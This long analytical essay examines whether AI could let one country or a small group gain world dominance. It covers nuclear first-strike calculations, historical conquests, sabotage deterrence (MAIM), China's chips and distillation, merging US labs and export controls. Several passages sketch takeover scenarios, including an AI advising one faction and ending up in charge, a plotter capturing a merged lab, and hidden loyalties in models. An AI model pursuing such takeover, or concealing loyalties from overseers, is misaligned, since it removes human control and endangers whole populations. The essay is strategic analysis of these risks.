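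A tenfold cut would bring the cost of Pimpale's interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. The article's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, building and launching rockets accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 70 to 80 per cent. Part of that cost is engineers' pay and suppliers' research, which AI could also reduce, but the companies would still have to pay for metal and welding.

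Being much richer helps more directly. A country with nine times its rivals' combined output can spend $9 on defence for every $1 they spend on missiles while giving up the same share of its income. So Davidson's reply is plausible for a country that has already outgrown the rest of the world, but much weaker for one that is only two or three times as rich as its main rival.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

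No government can rehearse a surprise attack on every weapon a rival owns. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and doubts that the president would risk the country on that claim. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns, however, that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

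*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the attack leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. Suppose that D is 100, I is 1, and the attacker must destroy 100 enemy targets, each with the same independent chance of surviving.

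| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Smallest prize that justifies the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 12 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2 |

An attacker that is 99 per cent reliable against each target would need to gain more than the damage it risked. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, would make the attack tempting to a ruthless government. In practice the failures would be correlated, since one wrong assumption about decoys could spoil the whole attack.

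The formula also treats one surviving warhead as being as bad as hundreds. Many academics think this is nearly right, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a partial defence is worth having. A leader who shares the policymakers' view would need less certainty before threatening a rival.

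The paper concludes that an AI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, has no second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. This conclusion assumes an answer to the question Winter-Levy raised, since a country that lost the race would still have its submarines until the winner could find them.

How much warning the rival gets depends on the method. Putting thousands of interceptors into space takes years and is visible to everyone, so rivals have time to build more weapons. Better software for reading existing satellite images could arrive in weeks, and a rival might not know that its launchers had become easy to find. Winter-Levy thinks such hidden gains are a more likely source of sudden danger, though armed forces would still need time to test the software and change their plans. A frightened rival might also put its forces on higher alert, which would raise the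 risk of accidental war.

### Conquest by a few hundred men

Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger states. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that alone had superintelligence could overpower others as thoroughly as the Spanish conquerors overpowered the Aztecs. A member of Katja Grace's reading group made a similar comparison, and argued that luck was an unlikely explanation for the Spanish victories because a few hundred men had conquered a large empire twice, under Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru.

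Other members replied that the Spaniards had many more than a few hundred men on their side, because local enemies of both empires joined them. The invaders also took rulers hostage and brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advised one of them and somehow ended up in charge.

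The Mexican campaign supports both sides, because a tiny group took control but needed far more supporters to do it. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and later won over several hundred more, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses. When he took the city in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops, and smallpox had already killed much of the population, including an emperor.

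Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, just after a civil war had split the empire. Inca resistance lasted another forty years. Neither Pizarro nor Cortés kept control of the empire his small force had overthrown. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and the Spanish crown, a much larger power, sent viceroys to govern Peru and Mexico.

Kokotajlo later wrote an essay on these conquests that adds a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque. He captured Goa for Portugal in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, the latter with roughly a thousand men. Epidemics had not weakened his opponents as they had Cortés's, so disease can't be the whole explanation for such victories. Albuquerque won ports and control over shipping, but the large states of India and China continued to govern themselves.

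These cases show that a small force with better weapons and local allies can bring down a divided state. They are much weaker evidence that such a force could bring down a country with nuclear weapons, because the Aztecs and Incas could not strike Spain.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

During its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States also had about half of the world's industrial production, and its cities were undamaged. It still did not gain control of the world in the late 1940s, so a lead in wealth and technology does not automatically bring such control.

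One reason it didn't is that the United States had few bombs. It had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August.

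The American nuclear monopoly also did little to coerce the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it kept the city supplied by flying in food and coal for almost eleven months. Stalin apparently judged that the Americans would not start a nuclear war over Berlin.

American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. Winter-Levy says they did not expect the public to tolerate an unprovoked strike, and did not want another war or a reputation as the aggressor. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, was among those who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

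A country that led through AI might face weaker versions of both limits. If its factories doubled their output every year or faster, it would not have to wait three years for 50 weapons. And if a clique had taken over the country, the voters, allies and officers who made a first strike unthinkable in 1948 would have much less influence. A small controlling group might therefore use an advantage that a democracy with the same weapons would not.

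### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act before anyone achieves such dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that sole control of superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state, because its owner would either dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore rather risk a confrontation than wait.

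Rival states would also be able to sabotage an AI project, because a large data centre is visible and hard to protect, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Their responses could range from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and military strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Knowing this, no state would try to pull far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, and want governments to stabilise it with agreed warnings and inspections.

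The argument depends on rivals noticing the attempt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government might mistake an ordinary expansion of cloud computing for a bid for dominance and attack it, or might miss a real breakthrough. Counting chips and data centres would not reveal a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A model that finishes training leaves no trace like the radioactive dust that American aircraft collected within a week of the Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

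Rivals would also need a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research by a huge number of AI systems.

That line would be hard to apply. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, with none of it fully autonomous. A rival that waited for 100 per cent might have only months left, or less, while one that acted at 50 per cent would be attacking a company for using its own product. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can work. They point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would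 bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

Even well-timed sabotage may only slow a project down. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, but both projects continue at a slower pace.

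A delay can still matter a lot when leads are short. If the leader is two months ahead and sabotage delays it by three, it falls behind. But if sabotage delays both sides by three months, the leader is still two months ahead. The war games followed this second pattern. One-sided sabotage would therefore help a follower far more than the mutual sabotage that MAIM describes.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to change the leader's choice. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces the leader to spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest kinds of research. If the leader refuses every demand for inspection, its rivals also learn something about its intentions.

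Finally, the saboteur risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the familiar danger of nuclear war. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi adds that preventive strikes are historically rare, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme.

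The best precedents for sabotaging an AI project by force are attacks on nuclear programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, both do, so attacking them would be much more dangerous. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, but it is also more likely to cause only a delay.

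### Secrecy and survival

The threat of sabotage favours a project that few people know about. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10 per cent with 10 insiders and 63 per cent with 100. With 1,000, a leak is almost certain. Replacing researchers with AI systems would reduce the number of insiders without reducing the amount of research.

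A frontier project can hide what its data centres are used for, but not the buildings themselves. A company with millions of customers can easily explain why it owns a huge data centre, and satellite images can't show whether a secret research run or ordinary business is under way inside. A national programme to build superintelligence would attract much more attention. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would respond if the United States started one.

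Once rivals find out, size becomes an advantage. The largest of the 99 big data centres that Epoch AI tracks has only about 8 per cent of their combined capacity, so a country with many sites could continue after losing its biggest, unlike a project with only one. A large state can also pay for missile defence and threaten retaliation, which no company can do. A small nuclear state has some of this protection. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, could deter an invasion during the six-month race that Kokotajlo imagined, but the weapons would not stop an embargo from cutting off its supply of metals.

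A handful of people could prepare in secret to seize a nuclear-armed state, then take over an arsenal that hundreds of thousands had built and maintained. When General Pervez Musharraf took power in Pakistan in October 1999, seventeen months after the country's nuclear tests, other governments responded with sanctions and the Commonwealth suspended Pakistan, but no country invaded.

The group that seized power would still need crews willing to launch its nuclear weapons, and rivals might doubt that the crews would obey. But few governments would risk an attack to find out. The arsenal would protect the group from foreign armies but would not give it power over the other eight nuclear states, whose weapons would deter it as they had deterred the previous government.

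## How China's position changes the answer

Eight foreign states have nuclear weapons that would deter a group that had seized the United States, but only China also has AI developers close to the frontier. That makes China the main outside obstacle to an American monopoly and the only other country that could plausibly try for one.

### Chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has AI computing capacity equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips this year and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The estimate includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 4.4 million if it has kept pace with the industry's growth. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese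 ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

Much of China's computing capacity depends on American technology. IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of it in 2027. IFP also expects the capacity China rents to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of next year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute China had at that point.

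Chinese chip makers are catching up faster in the number of chips they ship than in computing power. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44 per cent to 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese makers now have more than half of the home market, but that labs still train their best models on Nvidia's chips.

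The best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000.

Huawei's shipments are consistent with the top of that range. At the first half's rate, it would ship about 1.1 million chips this year. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that one B300 does about seven times as much raw arithmetic as a chip from Huawei's newest series. At that ratio, Huawei's shipments this year would equal about 160,000 B300s, or a little over 2 per cent of American production.

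Manufacturing holds Huawei back. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chip foundry, work, against 90 per cent at the Taiwanese firm TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips to get the same number of working ones. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

In January the American government began to consider export licences for Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100, and for comparable chips. Meanwhile, Congress was showing interest in restricting China's remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

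On 19 November a US rule took effect for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule could delay the next flagship model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, which had been planned for November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another leading lab, said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

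### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares open-weight models with the first public proprietary model to reach the same score on an index of tests. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models but was 93 days behind. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in mid-November but kept its weights private.

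Other estimates are longer. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the new limits on chips and distillation could widen it to nine months.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because a lab's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. If a lab releases a model every six months and is 64 days behind at each release, it will be about 245 days behind just before the next one and about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average would be eight months even if every new model were as competitive as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Releases by other Chinese labs fill some of these gaps.

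All these figures compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine.

### People, money, electricity and factories

China may already have more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States. According to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37 per cent of them work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, and the ratio could reach two to one in China's favour by 2028 if the past decade's trend continues.

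Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this changes much at the frontier. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American labs, and a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less freedom to try new ideas. The labs are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount.

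America's advantage in money is much clearer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's four major players. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending, which CFR puts at $900 billion over a decade for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. Even if all of it had gone to AI, it would average $90 billion a year, less than a third of American private investment in 2025. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

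China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and, by Heffernan's account, added more than eight times as much new generating capacity in 2025. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it doesn't solve their shortage of chips. Heffernan estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity.

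China accounts for close to 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, against about 17 per cent for the United States, and in recent years it has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. In written testimony to Congress, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers concentrate more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on AGI. The robots still need better software, though. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a conference in Beijing in August that the industry was approaching its "ChatGPT moment" but had yet to make the critical breakthroughs (Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*).

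### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also said distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work.

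In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. ChinaTalk describes a later Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. At 1,000 tokens an exchange and $10 per million tokens, that campaign would have cost about $1.5 million. If the exchanges were long coding sessions, it would have cost perhaps ten times as much, which is still under 1% of the cost of a $2.3 billion training run.

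At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard method and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing concrete, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation. Distillation is legal and common, but the American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the Chinese defence doesn't address.

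Reuters also reported on a team in Shanghai that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build training examples for an Alibaba model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The size of distillation's effect is harder to settle. IFP's estimate starts from the 16-fold difference in compute. At the rates used earlier, a developer needs about a thirteenth of today's frontier compute to match the frontier of a year ago, so one with a sixteenth should be about 13 months behind. IFP gets the same 13 months, compares it with the observed lag of about 6.5, and attributes the other 6.5 to distillation. Each halving of a follower's compute adds a little over three months to its lag, so if IFP is right, distillation has helped Chinese labs as much as quadrupling their compute would have.

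The Chinese labs' own explanation is better engineering. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. An analyst interviewed by Osmonbekov said Chinese labs had found algorithms that cut the computation needed for attention, which relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of about ten. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains the gap, because American labs can run more experiments and can copy efficient Chinese methods once those are public. But it thinks being behind brings other savings, since Chinese labs can buy the same training data a few months later for much less and adopt efficient methods that American labs have already shown to work.

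The coming year will partly test this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation had shortened the Chinese lag by 6.5 months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards 13 months. But distillers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. The new limits on overseas data centres will also widen the gap. In VOA's article, Chan expects the distillation defences to hurt before the compute shortage does, because they affect the frequent updates between flagship models, while the shortage will mainly hurt the big training runs.

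### A follower with its own chips

Chinese labs are less than a year behind American ones and have millions of chips in China. Most of them publish their best models, so other countries get the technology too, and nobody can recall a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro once people have downloaded it. As long as American labs keep selling their best models, competition this close makes a quick monopoly unlikely.

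China is a weaker check on a group that keeps its model secret than on a company that sells access to one, because Chinese labs would have nothing to distil. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind American labs if it could not follow them, and its lag behind a secret model would grow towards that figure.

Chinese labs would also have fewer AI workers. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, a lab with an equally good model can run only a sixteenth as many copies. That might be enough to find and fix the same software flaws, but not to match the leader's research or production.

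How long an American lead would have to be depends on how the leader plans to use it. If US output doubled every year, a seven-month head start over the rest of the world would raise its share of world output from a quarter to only about a third. Reaching half would take about 19 months, which is longer than China's estimated lag would be even if its labs learned nothing from American models.

A much shorter lead could be enough in a software explosion. In the earlier model of automated research, the first doubling of software quality takes three months. Suppose China follows the same path seven months later, which is the length of today's lead. When the leader reaches its tenth doubling, its software is about 5 times as good as China's if the returns to research, *r*, are 1, 35 times if *r* is 1.2, and about 500 times if *r* is 2.

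The gap would close about seven months after the leader ran out of improvements, or somewhat later because China has fewer chips. In that time, the leader would have to permanently stop research in China, which has nuclear weapons and its own ability to sabotage data centres. So the present lead is enough only if returns to research are high and superhuman software can disable a major power within months. Otherwise, the lead would have to be closer to a year and a half.

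### China as a candidate

China's leaders already command a state, so they wouldn't need a coup to gain one. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, has seven members. One of them, Xi Jinping, also heads the commission that commands the armed forces. The seven direct a country with about a fifth of world output, and they could order its AI companies to merge.

A group in China would have a better chance if the outcome depended on factories and robots. Forethought thinks China is more likely to pass half of world output if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-out. If output depended entirely on factories and a country could double its factories every year, China, which has 30 per cent of them, would need a head start of about 15 months to reach half. A country starting with a quarter would need 19 months. But Chinese labs are months behind in the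 software that would run the robots. If that software spread everywhere at once, all countries would start doubling together and China would keep its current share, which is well above that of the United States but less than half of the total.

Sytsma also sees a route for China that relies on deploying AI widely and building infrastructure rather than on having the best model. The RAND simulations give it little support. Only 82 of 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold income gap without an intelligence explosion, and in nearly all of those 82 the leader did so by spending its AI income on more computing hardware, which is what China has the most trouble getting.

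The shortage of chips is a much smaller obstacle to control at home. Replacing 100,000 officials with AI, at one H100 each, would take about 2 per cent of China's present compute. Chinese models might also be more likely to comply. In Andrew Hall's test of requests that would help an authoritarian government, DeepSeek's model resisted far less often than Claude did.

China's leaders still need the cooperation of generals, provincial officials and security services. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping could evidently replace even his most senior supporters, but he also had reason to distrust them. Ordinary people can matter too. In late 2022 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions about two weeks after protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities.

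These checks are weaker than American ones in one important way, because no Chinese court would return a seized company to its owners, as the Supreme Court did with the steel mills in 1952. They depend mostly on the people who carry out orders, and AI could replace many of those people. An AI-run bureaucracy would therefore be especially useful to a leadership that already faces few legal limits. But it would secure only one state, and the other nuclear powers would remain.

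### One American project

American officials and executives often cite China as a reason to move fast. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The same reasoning can justify merging the American labs into one national project. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that the first superintelligence will dominate the world and that a lead of months could be decisive. For people who believe this and consider China a serious contender, staying ahead can outweigh almost any worry about concentrated power at home.

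If four equal American labs merged and put all their compute into one project, it would have four times the compute of any one of them. By a rough estimate, that would put it ahead by a little over six months, at three months per doubling, and nearly double the lead over China. IFP thinks the United States loses about the same amount of time to distillation, so American labs might get a similar gain from better defences without merging.

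China could merge its labs too. If the six companies in the September accusation were equal in size and pooled their compute, they would gain about eight months, more than the American merger did. If the American merger provoked this response, the United States would have a slightly shorter lead than before, and each country would have a single project that a small group could capture.

Merging the labs is dangerous at home because it removes labs that might refuse to help a plotter. Suppose the leaders of each lab have an independent one-in-ten chance of going along with an illegal order to help a president stay in power. Merging four labs into one project lowers the chance that a plotter finds a willing lab from 34 per cent to 10 per cent. But when one of four labs complies, the other three still have models about as good, which courts, newspapers and loyal officers can use. If a merged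 project complies, nobody else has a comparable model. Merging therefore raises the chance that the plotter controls all the frontier models from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

These chances would not really be independent, because a president could pressure all four labs at once. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly, which also suggests that one lab's refusal may not persuade the others to refuse.

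Rivalry with China gives less reason to hurry than Sacks suggests. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its labs down without losing its lead, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. If compute doubles every three months, American labs that gave up half of theirs would lose only about three months. Holding back releases would shrink the lead even less, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from.

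Qian thinks better numbers will not settle the matter. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably regulate AI, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is long enough, there will always be an argument for a merger, and a merged project could outlast the emergency it was created for, as the Manhattan Project's weapons complex did.

### What export controls buy

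Even very strict American export controls would lengthen China's lag by only a few months. The Institute for Progress estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in compute gained from 2026 production. That would imply a lead of 14 to 18 months before any help from distillation, compared with 13 months for a 16-fold advantage. The comparison is rough because the 21- to 49-fold figure covers a year's production, while the 16-fold figure covers the compute that labs can use.

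If the November rule on overseas data centres ended all Chinese renting abroad, China would have 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. That is about a third less, and would set it back about two months. Individual labs could lose much more. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips.

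Critics think the controls help China become independent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that they coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese labs later published. Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled in a year, and it says its Ascend 960DT training chip will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complains that the controls forced his company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

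IFP replies that Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington sells. Events this year support that view. Washington reopened the way to H200 sales in January, but Beijing makes Chinese companies seek approval to import American chips that can legally be sold to them. Regulators have also told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips, according to Heffernan. So Huawei would have had customers anyway. Low yields and scarce memory limit its output more than weak demand does, and selling American chips to China would mostly add to the country's total compute.

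China could also become self-sufficient in AI chips and still lag behind. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI forecast that Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia at least until 2030. Chinese developers also have little experience of training without foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

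Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but make China less vulnerable later. A group hoping to monopolise AI from inside the United States would therefore have its best opportunity in the next few years, while Washington can still cut China off from much of its compute. After that, China's chips might be worse, but no American government, lawful or not, could cut off the supply. The controls will have made an American monopoly easier if AGI arrives before Chinese factories can supply the country's labs, but they may have made one harder if it arrives a decade from now.

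### The same world without China

Suppose that China and everything it produces disappeared and nothing else changed. The table applies some of the calculations in this and earlier sections to the world with China and the world without it.

| | With China | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | 177 days |
| Head start the United States needs to reach half of world output, if output doubles yearly | 19 months | 14 months |
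| Growth the United States and its allies need to reach 90% of world output | 396-fold | 11-fold |
| Other states with nuclear weapons | 8 | 7 |
| Soldiers who must refuse to stop the president in the half-automated example | 667 of 1,000 | 667 of 1,000 |

Without China, a monopoly over the world would be much easier to achieve. The best open-weight model on Raschka's index would be Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Anyone relying on free models would be twice as far behind the frontier and would depend on an American company's willingness to keep publishing them. The allies' position would change most, with their share of world output rising from about half to 63 per cent. They could then reach 90 per cent after an 11-fold expansion, whereas with China in the picture they might run into physical limits first.

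China's disappearance would hardly help a single American company, because its closest rivals are other American labs, which are typically weeks behind. It would help more if the government merged the labs or shut the others down. A merged project would gain the most, because no other country has a lab that competes for first place. Even that project could not easily dominate the world, since Russia would still have its submarines.

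China's position would make little difference to a takeover of one state from within. Chinese chips and factories hardly affect whether American soldiers obey an unlawful order, or whether engineers notice a hidden loyalty in a model. Beijing is also unlikely to send troops to stop a takeover in another country. The loss of Chinese open-weight models would slightly hinder both sides. A plotter would lose some capable models that rarely refuse, and a newspaper or court resisting the plotter would have to use older free models or pay an American lab.

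The rivalry with China matters more than China's AI models. Fear of China is one of the strongest reasons for an American government to run a secret project, merge its labs or give poorly tested AI systems control of weapons. Without that fear, a president who wanted to do these things would have to give Congress and the army another reason.
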